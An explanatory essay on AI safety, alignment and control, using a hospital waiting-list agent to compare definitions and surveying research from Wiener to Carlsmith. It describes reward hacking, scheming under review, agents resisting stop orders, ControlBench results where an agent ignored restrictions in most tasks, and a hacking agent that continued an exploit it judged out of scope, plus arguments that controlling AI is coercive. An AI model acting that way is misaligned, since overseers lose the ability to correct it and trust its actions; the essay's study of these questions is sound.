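# AI safety, alignment and control: what the research aims to ensure and how success would be judged

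## What AI safety research worries about, and its basic terms

AI safety is the research and practice aimed at reducing harm from AI systems. The phrase can cover anything from a chatbot's bad medical advice to the end of civilisation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, divides the field's agenda into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after their release, and helping society to withstand failures. The main concern here is large-scale harm, particularly from an AI system that might pursue goals nobody intended or might reach a position where people can no longer correct it. Both worries begin with the way developers make these systems.

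### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Each weight sets the strength of one connection between simple processing units, which are arranged in layers. Text enters the first layer, each layer transforms it, and the last layer outputs a prediction. The weights are random at first, so the output is noise. A procedure called training then changes the weights.

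In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The training algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. In symbols, for weights θ and a text x₁, x₂, and so on, the algorithm lowers the sum of −log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), which shrinks as the model puts more probability on the actual next token. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing. Grammar, facts, styles of argument and knowledge of how people behave all help with predicting the next token, so a model learns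 them without anyone listing them.

The pretrained model will continue almost any text, helpfully or not. A second stage, post-training, makes it useful to people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate the model's answers, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely. Usually a second model learns to predict the ratings, because no company can hire enough people to grade every answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judge with an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or an answer matches the known solution. In both methods, the algorithm raises the average reward, and developers alternate training with testing until they are satisfied with the results.

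The developer chooses the text, the raters, the tests and the score, and the algorithm finds weights that do well on the score. No one writes a goal into the model. Training shapes behaviour, often very effectively, but it selects for performance on the cases that came up in training, and more than one disposition can produce the same performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Fetching the coin and going to that spot had earned identical rewards during training, so the score could not have favoured one over the other. Stating the goal in plain English does not help by itself, because a written instruction is one more input, and the model's response to it depends on the weights that training produced.

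An engineer can read ordinary software, such as a lift's control program, and find the lines that stop the lift from moving with its doors open. An AI model contains no such lines, and its inner workings remain poorly understood. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) concludes that developers cannot rely on established software safety methods alone, because those methods assume a control structure that humans programmed explicitly.

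### The basic terms

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as running code. An agent asked to fix a fault in a program will search the files, edit them, run the tests and try again if they fail. Developers build an agent by adding software that gives a model tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer to operate. An agent's bad action takes effect immediately, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does little until a person acts on it.

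A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a property that nobody can measure directly. For example, a rater's approval can be a proxy for whether an answer is correct. A proxy can improve when the property itself does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making their answers more accurate.

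In reward hacking, a model scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might write a program that returns the expected answers for those tests and works for nothing else. A model can do this without malice or a long-term plan. Reward hacking also interferes with developers' tests of a model, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until the model is in use.

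Researchers call a system misaligned when its goals or behaviour depart from a stated target, such as what its operator wants, though they disagree about what the target should be. Scheming is a narrower and more alarming possibility, the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective. For example, a model might behave well under review because good reviews lead to its release, then behave differently afterwards. Although such terms seem to presuppose a mind, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by its effects, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about consciousness. Scheming also requires an objective and a strategy, which are hard to establish from outputs alone.

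Loss of control means that AI systems have gained power nobody meant them to have and humans can no longer correct them. An example would be an agent that manages a company's servers and keeps running after its operators order it to stop, with nobody else able to stop it either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control could happen only if a system had the necessary capabilities, tended to use them harmfully, and people had deployed it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

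The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, finds only weak plausibility for such scenarios, but still recommends continued monitoring as models become more autonomous. Casper and Mindermann sound more worried. They regard behaviour that undermines human control as an early warning and already a major practical challenge for safety testing. These positions are compatible, since some elements of a loss-of-control scenario can be present while the full scenario remains poorly supported.

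Superintelligence is AI vastly better than human experts at almost every cognitive task. Such a system would outdo the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and generals at their own work, so a program that only beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify. The other definitions do not require superintelligence, but much of the field's early writing was written with it in mind.

### Where the names came from

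The mathematician Norbert Wiener described both worries long before the field existed. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that adjusted their play from the record of past games and could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Such machines work too fast for their makers to follow how they reach their conclusions, so by the time anyone understands what has gone wrong, it may be too late to step in. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output makes so many unsaleable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before knowing to stop it. Wiener argued that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt in time needs to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This argument contains two safeguards, getting the purpose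 right and keeping the power to interfere, and researchers have argued about their relative importance ever since.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, focused almost entirely on the AI's purpose. He defined "Friendly AI" as AI that makes real-world plans and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out any solution that relied on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because it would fail once the system improved. The book-length text also contains an early version of a now familiar thought experiment, in which an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and wipes out humanity in the process. Yudkowsky answered that the story horrifies people only because they all recognise the behaviour as unfriendly, and that an AI which fully shared this understanding might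 need no crude restrictions. However, an AI could understand what people would object to without acting on that understanding.

The phrase "control problem" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which compared humanity's possible future with the present state of gorillas, whose survival depends largely on humans. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher explained that Bostrom treated control as an unusual principal-agent problem. Ordinarily, such a problem arises when one party relies on another to act on its behalf but can't be sure that it will, as when an investor relies on a fund manager. In Bostrom's version, people must rely on a superintelligence they have made. One set of remedies was to limit what the AI can do, an approach Yudkowsky had declined to count on.

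The term "alignment" caught on in the same year, and it is still unclear who chose it. The computer scientist Russell (2014) wrote of a "value alignment problem" in *Of myths and moonshine*, an online essay of 14 November. In a passage that the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced, he called for intelligence that is "provably aligned with human values". Meanwhile the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published Yudkowsky's text under an earlier name, was drafting a research agenda. The drafts still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls in the thread that Russell suggested the term, but another contributor asked Russell in person, and he denied coining it. A second thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, mentions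 a 2002 conference paper on "value alignment" by Shapiro and Shachter, which hardly anyone cited.

MIRI deliberately dropped "value" from "value alignment" so that readers would not think learning human values was the whole problem. Russell later settled on "the problem of control". For some years, "alignment" and "control" were rival names for much the same thing, so older texts may use either.

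### Five concrete problems

Researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to turn these worries into ordinary machine learning research in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper is about accidents, cases where a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. It sorts five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

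| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that defeats its point | Covers a mess with something it cannot see through |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Must tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone without asking every time |
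| Safe exploration | Learning by trial and error includes disastrous trials | Experiments with a wet mop on an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The new setting differs from the training setting | Applies office habits on a factory floor |

A designer can subtract reward for breaking the vase, but a real building holds too many things the robot shouldn't break for anyone to list. The designer could instead penalise change in general by subtracting d(sᵢ, s₀), the distance between the present state of the world and its starting state. The robot would then resist every change, including those that other people make. Measuring change against what would have happened if the robot had stood still fixes this problem, but standing still is not always safe, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box.

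Penalising influence works little better. One standard measure, empowerment, is the most information an agent's choice of actions can carry about the future state of the world. A button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as at most one bit, however much harm pressing it would do, because the agent can only press it or not. Amodei and colleagues present all these ideas as starting points for research. The problems with them show that "do the job and don't wreck anything" is very hard to write as a formula.

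*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* avoided focusing on superintelligence, arguing that extreme scenarios were unnecessary for discussing accidents and tended to produce imprecise speculation. It did argue that the problems were likely to grow as AI systems became more autonomous, because a person can catch a mistake when a system only makes recommendations but might not have that chance when it acts directly. The spread of AI agents since then seems to support that expectation. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the five problems with real-world cases to look for aspects of each that existing frameworks had not adequately addressed.

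### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, a separate field, also study the harm that AI does, but they concentrate on fairness, accountability and transparency in systems that people already use. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose interests the objective served.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics researchers are. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and filtered them first by keyword and then with a language model, which left 6,442. By the keywords they matched, 44.6 percent of these papers were purely about safety, 45.9 percent purely about ethics, and 9.5 percent mixed. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 researchers with at least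 two papers in the set and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within a single group.

That figure is striking, but some of the others are weaker evidence of a split. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the two groups, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility. (The abstract attributes a similar figure to 5 percent of papers, but the results concern authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the share was still 86.4 percent, so most of this concentration has little to do with which group authors belong to. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs connect, compared with an expected 21.5 percent with random labels. But pairs of ethics researchers connect even less often, at 15.0 percent. The study also leaves out preprints, journals and company reports, and it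 counts only joint authorship, so it misses researchers who use each other's work without writing together.

Part of the distance comes from a disagreement about priorities. Critics of safety research argue that attention to speculative catastrophes draws money and talent away from present harms, which often fall on marginalised people. Engineers complain that they can seldom work out from a call for justice what to change in a model or its training. Both groups, however, want to see inside opaque models and want humans to supervise them reliably.

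The disagreement also bears on what "safe" should mean. Anyone who calls an AI system safe has to say whether the work was supposed to ensure that the system does what its operator wants, that people can always correct it, that it causes no catastrophe, or something broader. They also have to say what evidence would show that the work succeeded. Test scores, human ratings and a record of use without incidents are all proxies, and a model may learn to do well on them without learning what they are meant to measure.

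## What alignment and control each ask of an AI system

Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent to cut the waiting list for hip operations from 4,000 names to 3,000 by the end of the month. The agent can edit the booking database, so it deletes 1,000 names, although nobody has had an operation. Almost everyone would call this a failure, but it isn't obvious what failed. The agent may have misunderstood the manager, ignored the manager, or even done exactly what the manager secretly hoped for. Someone also decided to let it edit the database. Researchers who define alignment, control and safety differently will disagree about what to blame and what to fix.

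### Trying to do what the operator wants

The narrowest common definition of alignment comes from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His model is a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. Such an assistant can misread an instruction or overlook a side effect, and might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, without being any less aligned, because the word describes motives. For the same reason, extra knowledge would make the assistant more useful but no more aligned.

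In Christiano's example, A goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks H likes them, but H prefers oranges. If "what H wants" means the particular thing H wants, A is not trying to get it. If the phrase describes A's general aim of doing whatever H wants, A is trying but has made a mistake. Philosophers call these the de re and de dicto readings, and Christiano intends the de dicto one. An aligned A would also try to follow H's preferences about when to ask questions. It would weigh how much the choice matters to H, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be, and it could misjudge this too.

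Suppose the hospital agent deletes 1,000 real patients' entries because it mistakes them for duplicates and thinks the manager wants an accurate list. This agent is aligned in Christiano's sense. Now suppose the agent knows that the manager wants more patients treated, but deletes the entries because training rewarded it for shorter lists. The damage is the same, but this agent is misaligned. Better records would have prevented the first agent's mistake, but they would not have stopped the second agent and might have made it more efficient at shortening the list.

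We can apply this distinction only as well as we can tell what an AI is trying to do, and Christiano admits that his definition is "extremely imprecise". He thinks it is a mistake to infer a system's motives from the objective that its training optimised, since evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness and people do not generally set out to maximise it. He finds "wants" even more troublesome than "trying". The hospital manager, for example, may want shorter waits, a quiet month and a good report for the ministry without ever having ranked them. Christiano treats working out what "wants" should mean as part of the alignment problem, and in 2018 he hoped that progress on the problem would lead to a more precise concept.

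### The dispute over the word

Other researchers, especially at MIRI, have used "alignment" to mean the whole task of developing advanced AI that produces good outcomes in the world when it is run. This sense is now often called outcome alignment, while Christiano's is called intent alignment. Judged by outcomes, the mistaken agent failed as badly as the score-chasing one, because the patients lost their places in both cases.

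Supporters of the broad sense say that MIRI used it first. They also worry that researchers who pursue a neat technical concept will lose sight of the result they care about. They deny that the word must refer to motives, since two countries can be aligned because their circumstances push them the same way. Their opponents find it strange to call an AI aligned if it would kill everyone given the chance to get away with it.

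Christiano grants that a broader definition is defensible, but he likes it less because it includes many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques. In later discussion he also asked whether making an AI better at predicting the world would count as alignment work, since better predictions tend to improve outcomes. If it does, "alignment" no longer separates what an AI aims at from how capable it is. That seems a good reason for someone planning research to keep the narrow sense, though a patient whose name has vanished will care only about the outcome. The dispute also creates ambiguity in practice, because someone who calls alignment the most urgent problem in the world could mean either sense.

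### What to align an AI with

Even the narrow sense does not specify what an AI should take a person to want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) separates the technical question of how to give an AI values from the normative question of which values to give it. He considers a series of possible targets. The hospital agent's deletion would be judged differently under each.

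An agent aligned with *instructions* does what it is told, which may not be what the person wanted. King Midas had this trouble when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Gabriel's modern example is an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It found that it could do this by going round in circles without finishing the race.

Aligning an AI with *intentions* closes that gap. The manager meant "treat people sooner", which the deletion does not do. An AI may need a rich understanding of language, culture and institutions to grasp intentions reliably. Even if it understands them perfectly, intentions can be ignorant or malicious. If the manager intends to strike off patients before an inspection, an AI that follows intentions will help remove them.

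An AI could instead infer *revealed preferences* from what people do. Gabriel points to a difficulty that Ng and Russell called degeneracy, which is that any observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every action equally good. A manager who keeps postponing difficult operations may prefer easy ones or may just be short of surgeons, and the booking records are consistent with either explanation. An AI can also learn little from behaviour about rare situations such as emergencies. And people adapt to hardship, so patients who have stopped complaining might appear content with a two-year wait.

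*Informed preferences* are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. This target removes errors caused by ignorance, but Hume thought that reason and full information were compatible with any goal, including a cruel one. Gabriel therefore considers *interests*, meaning what is objectively good for a person. Deleting a patient's name is plainly against that patient's interests, and people disagree less about the basics of well-being (health, shelter, relationships) than about rationality. But two patients can have an equal interest in the same operating slot, and knowing their interests does not settle who should have it.

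The last target is *values*, meaning what an individual or a society believes the agent morally ought to do. Gabriel favours principles of this kind because they can combine the other targets. For example, an agent might follow the manager's directions except where they would harm someone. But somebody has to choose the principles, and it is unclear who has the right to.

The choice of training method may already narrow the choice of values. Gabriel therefore doubts the "simple thesis", the idea that we can build an AI able to hold any values and decide later which ones to give it. Reinforcement learning maximises reward, which makes it a natural fit for utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one producing the most happiness. A rule such as "never strike off one patient for the sake of others" is a limit on maximising, and it may be hard to guarantee that an agent trained on reward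 will respect it.

### Outer and inner alignment

Even when people agree on a target, training can miss it in two ways. The training objective may not capture what people want (a failure of outer alignment), or the model may not learn that objective (a failure of inner alignment). *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), citing a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, says that a model may instead learn a different objective that merely correlates with the right one during training.

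If the hospital agent's developers rewarded it for a shorter list, the failure is an outer one, because deleting names is the best way to earn that reward. Suppose they instead reward only completed operations, but in the training cases names left the list only after surgery. "Complete operations" and "remove names" then earn the same reward in training, just as the coin and its usual location did for the coin-collecting agent. A model that learned to remove names would appear to work correctly until somebody gave it permission to delete them. The developers could not find this fault by inspecting their objective, because the objective was correct.

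The philosopher Travis LaCroix thinks a good objective is only one of three things alignment needs. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) uses the principal-agent framework from economics to sort misalignment by its source. The objective may be wrong, which roughly matches outer misalignment. The people in charge may lack the information to check the agent's work. Or the agent may serve some people at the expense of others, as when it pleases a manager and harms patients. Progress on one problem does not guarantee progress on the others. LaCroix therefore wants people to ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what sacrifices, and sees this as a question for institutions more than for engineers.

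The framework is useful for the hospital, where a weekly audit of deletions might help more than a better-designed reward. Its weakness is LaCroix's view that an AI has no inherent values, only an objective function that people program. That view leaves little room for inner misalignment and conflicts with Christiano's point about evolution.

### Control, old and new

Christiano explains in a postscript that Bostrom used "control problem" to mean the problem of coping with the possibility that an AI has different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one way to cope, because it aims to prevent that difference. Another is to put the AI in a very secure box, which doesn't change its preferences. Christiano used to write about the "AI control problem" but changed the name after some people objected.

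Today "control" usually means keeping a system safe whatever its motives are, which is the part he set aside. Casper and Mindermann call for better methods of both alignment and control. They also worry that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which makes it harder for people to verify the oversight itself. Their companion report on agents begins with the principle of least privilege, under which an agent gets only the access its task requires. The hospital could let the agent propose removals and have a booking clerk approve each one. Then even an agent with terrible motives could not remove anyone by itself. If an agent has full access to the database and nobody can revoke that access, control has failed, even if the agent has good motives, is competent and has never made a mistake.

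Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* that controllability should be a research goal in its own right. They call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it works normally when nobody is doing so. They want orders from a higher authority to take priority over the agent's current task, a stop order to halt the whole course of action, and restrictions to bind the system whether or not training has encouraged it to comply. They also want the restrictions to last through long tasks and the system to keep records that people can inspect afterwards.

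ControlBench, built to show that present safeguards fall short, is a set of 900 high-risk tasks for agents, with 150 in each of six categories. Each task gives the agent an objective and a restriction it should respect. In tests without added safeguards, OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, carried on with the restricted behaviour in 63 percent of tasks. Two kinds of publicly available safety add-on reduced this to 58 and 59 percent.

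These numbers show that the add-ons did little, but they are weaker evidence that controllability differs from alignment. Li and colleagues generated the tasks with adversarial prompting strategies, and many involve acts such as unauthorised access to a system. A high score may therefore partly reflect the model's willingness to comply with harmful requests, which better alignment training might reduce. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test a system with the enforced controls they recommend. Their conceptual argument is stronger. Alignment shapes what a system does by default, and people need control when that default turns out to be wrong or when they disagree about it.

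They give the same answer to the objection that sufficiently aligned models would defer to people anyway. They answer the claim that existing filters and monitors already provide control by arguing that such tools tend to check one request or action at a time and do not keep authority over the whole task. They concede that control has drawbacks, including needless interruptions and more complicated systems, and that someone must decide who gets to override the AI. They think the drawbacks are worth accepting where failures are dangerous. But the question of who decides needs more than a concession, because a perfectly controllable agent will delete the names if the manager with authority over it says so.

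Other objections concern the AI itself. According to *Against Coercion* (2026), controlling a sophisticated reasoning agent amounts to threatening to modify or terminate it unless it complies. Such threats can work only on a system that values its own survival, yet developers instruct their models to regard themselves as passive tools. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) endorses Totschnig's warning that keeping a very capable AI under control could provoke the catastrophe it is supposed to prevent, because each side would be vulnerable to the other and might choose conflict over cooperation. On alignment, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that if people create AI systems that merit moral consideration, aligning them without mistreating them will be extremely hard. Not creating such systems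 would avoid the problem, but Bradley and Saad suspect this may be unrealistic.

All these arguments depend on AI systems having interests, or at least behaving as though they did. If they do, the arguments are strong against threats of shutdown and forced retraining. They are much weaker against the booking clerk's approval, which threatens nobody. People accept similar limits on their own access at work.

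### Why safety engineers want more than good intentions

Engineers who certify aircraft or railway signals use "safety" in another sense, and some of them think AI researchers have confused its meaning. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) argues that alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what a system should do to satisfy people's needs, rather than a safety property. Safety means preventing the system from harming its surroundings, even when it does exactly what its makers intended.

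Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. One system requirement is that the car must get into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The safety requirement comes from asking what could go wrong when the car changes lanes, how bad that would be and how likely, and could not be derived from the driver's wish to turn left. Khlaaf wants developers to specify the conditions in which a system is designed to operate so that they can answer those questions. This is difficult for a general-purpose model that people use for almost anything.

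The hospital agent can fail this test without deleting anyone from the waiting list. Suppose the manager sincerely wants more patients treated, and the agent books the quickest operations first. The list shrinks to 3,000 because 1,000 people have had surgery, and the manager is delighted. But a few patients who need complicated hip operations have waited longer and can no longer walk. A safety engineer would have asked about such patients at the start and might have required that no booking push an urgent case past its clinical deadline.

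Khlaaf even says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety. That seems too strong, because a misaligned agent is a source of hazards, and making it less likely to pursue the wrong goal should reduce risk, much as training drivers does. An AI aligned with values, Gabriel's broadest target, would also care about the patients who can't walk, though it might not know about them. Khlaaf would reply that good intentions, however broad, do not replace the work of finding hazards.

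The table applies the definitions to six versions of the hospital story. Control counts as failing if the agent can do harm that no authorised person approved or could stop.

| What happens | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Control | Engineering safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent mistakes patients for duplicates and deletes them | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| The agent knows the manager wants treatment but deletes names for the score | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
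| It has the same motive, but a clerk refuses the deletions | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the check is reliable |
| The manager wants the names gone before an inspection, and the agent obliges | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The agent books quick operations first, with approval, and urgent patients get worse | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The agent does good work, but nobody can revoke its access | Pass | Pass so far | Fail | Fail |

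The clerk's case shows a problem with judging alignment by results. No patient has been harmed, so the results look good, but the agent would delete the names in a hospital without a clerk.

### Does alignment have a target at all?

The computer scientist Gerrit Großmann thinks there is a more basic problem than competing definitions. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), he first argues that alignment is not well defined, and gives two reasons.

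One problem is hindsight. Nobody can observe intentions directly, and an "intention" may be an instruction, a broader goal or whatever the user would have endorsed. So after something goes wrong, people can always say that the harm was unintended and the system misaligned. If every bad outcome counts as misalignment, the word explains nothing, because no evidence could count against it. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Everyone at the time might have called the system aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, the system would be judged misaligned decades after the fact under a standard based on consequences. Courts avoid this in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known when they acted, and Großmann wants the same for AI.

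The other reason is that human values are not a single fixed target. People disagree about what they want from an AI. Even a narrow goal such as removing bias from a model requires contestable choices. One well-known method removes the association between "receptionist" and women but keeps the one between "queen" and women, so somebody had to decide which was a stereotype. It is also hard to infer what people want from their behavior. What they want also changes, and sometimes the AI causes the change, a problem Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, after a few years of monthly reports from the agent, the hospital's staff might come to regard the length of the list as what matters.

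The argument about hindsight works against using outcome alignment to diagnose a particular system, but not against a target that people fix beforehand. If the hospital writes down that no patient may leave the list without treatment or a doctor's decision, people can tell whether a deletion breaks the rule without waiting to see who suffers. Großmann accepts that alignment with a specified target is testable in principle, and notes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR count unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it does harm. In a 2026 hacking incident that METR investigated, one agent's behaviour could be called misaligned without hindsight, because the agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" and that it should continue anyway.

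Fixed rules have gaps, though. The agent could move 1,000 patients to a second list marked "suspended", which the rule does not mention. The manager would object that this was obviously not the intention, and would probably be right, but Großmann could fairly reply that nobody had written the intention down. The more open-ended an agent's work, the more of its behaviour the rules will fail to cover. Verifying that a system will meet a written target in every situation is a separate problem.

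The lack of a single target for humanity seems less damaging. A plug is compatible with some sockets and not others, and "aligned" is similarly useful as long as people say what the system is aligned to. A target that changes can have dated versions, as laws do. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) accordingly treats alignment as a repeated process of teaching, feedback and adjustment between people and machines. But repetition doesn't help with performative target shift, and may make it worse. If the agent has changed what the staff want, asking them again will only confirm that it is doing well. Großmann's first argument therefore works against calling a system "aligned" without saying to what, but performative target shift remains a real difficulty even when the target is stated.

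### Fair processes and flourishing

If people must pick a target, they need a way to pick it that others can accept. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that alignment with intentions is incomplete, because an AI works in many settings and affects many people whose intentions conflict. They also consider the popular standard that an AI should be helpful, honest and harmless incomplete. In their view, both standards also lack proper justification, because neither adequately reflects the need to justify an AI's conduct to the people it affects. They propose aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process. By that standard, an agent that complies with the manager who wants names gone before an inspection is clearly misaligned, even though it meets the standard of intent alignment, because the patients had no say in a rule that allows this and would hardly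 have agreed to one.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming one correct set of values, but says that it moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but it may still be progress, because people who will never agree on how to rank hip patients can often agree that doctors and patients should both sit on the committee that ranks them. For similar reasons, people accept court verdicts and election results they dislike. The proposal is harder to apply to a model that people use in every country, because there is no committee whose authority they all recognise.

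The discussion so far has mostly been about stopping an AI from doing the wrong thing. An agent that left all 4,000 patients on the list and did nothing would have harmed nobody, at least directly. Laukkonen and colleagues, who include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, compare AI alignment to twentieth-century psychology, which for decades focused on mental illness and paid much less attention to living well. They call the present approach negative alignment and argue that it pushes models away from known failures but leaves them in a large region of behaviour that is merely "not-unsafe". Positive alignment would keep the safety requirements and add the aim of actively supporting human and ecological flourishing.

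Laukkonen and colleagues also hope that a positive aim would prevent some failures that developers now fix one at a time, such as models flattering their users. They cite studies in which positive psychology reduced psychiatric symptoms, but this is an analogy and not yet evidence about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith also counts access to AI's benefits as part of solving the alignment problem, but flourishing is a more demanding aim, and people disagree about it even more than about harm. Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that an AI with its own idea of the good life could become paternalistic. As a safeguard, they would let users and communities decide what flourishing means for them, so that a person could choose an AI that follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term goals.

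That answer works best when one person's choice doesn't affect other people, as when somebody asks an AI to help them drink less. On a surgical waiting list, an earlier operation for one patient means a later one for someone else, so the agent can't determine whom to book first from what each patient chooses.

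## Which outcomes would count as success

Even if a hospital's booking agent met every definition of alignment, control and safety, somebody else's AI might seize power, or thousands of well-behaved agents might together produce an outcome nobody wanted. So researchers also have to say which outcomes for the world they are trying to prevent, and which they would settle for.

### What makes a risk existential

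In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out early or permanently lose most of its potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Both definitions include extinction and some outcomes that people survive. Ord's examples are a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a dystopia that nobody can ever escape. A regime that fed and housed ten billion people while controlling them forever would be an existential catastrophe. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because Europe recovered. Not everyone uses the term so strictly. MIRI's *The Problem*, a statement of the institute's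 position, describes existential risk as the risk of human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes".

Loss of control and existential risk overlap but are not the same. An agent that keeps running one company's servers against orders is out of control, but the damage may be small and other people can rebuild. If AI systems took power everywhere and people could never get it back, humanity would probably have lost its long-term potential in Ord's sense, even if everyone lived comfortably. Whether this fits Bostrom's wording is more debatable, since an AI civilisation might itself count as intelligent life from Earth. A dictator could also cause an existential catastrophe without any AI escaping human control, by using perfectly obedient AI to make the dictatorship permanent.

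### Carlsmith's two goals

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) sorts outcomes by two goals. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, and Benefits means gaining access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, such as curing diseases or ending poverty. He sees the problem as being that pursuing Benefits can lead to a loss of control.

Carlsmith says an AI has "gone rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or acquiring resources without permission. In a full loss of control, rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and people are sidelined or dead. Many AIs with different aims could end up with all the power without coordinating, even while fighting among themselves, just as humans became the dominant species without any one group coordinating it.

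Carlsmith excludes cases in which people voluntarily hand power to AIs. He also excludes an AI that a doomsday cult builds to destroy the world, because it does what its designers intended. But he warns that handing over power voluntarily makes it easier to lose control later. An AI that already runs the police, for example, needs to seize much less power than one in a locked laboratory.

Benefits requires only access, so people have achieved it even if they could use superintelligent AI to cure cancer and choose not to. They can also achieve it in other ways, such as through narrower AI systems or technology that enhances human thinking, as long as the result is roughly as good.

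An outcome without Safety is a failure. Carlsmith calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure". He subdivides victory and costly non-failure by whether people built superintelligent agents and whether they learned to draw out the agents' main useful abilities safely.

| | Victory | Costly non-failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoiding** the problem: nobody builds superintelligent agents | Narrower AI or enhanced human thinking supplies the benefits | The world goes without them |
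| **Handling** it: people build the agents but cannot safely draw out their main abilities | The agents do only mathematics, say, and other AI does the rest | The agents stay locked up, and nothing replaces them |
| **Solving** it: people build the agents and can safely draw out their main abilities | The agents do the work that people ask of them | Impossible by definition |

Carlsmith placed the world of 2025 in the top right cell, though it may not stay there much longer. He hopes for victory but would accept costly non-failure if necessary.

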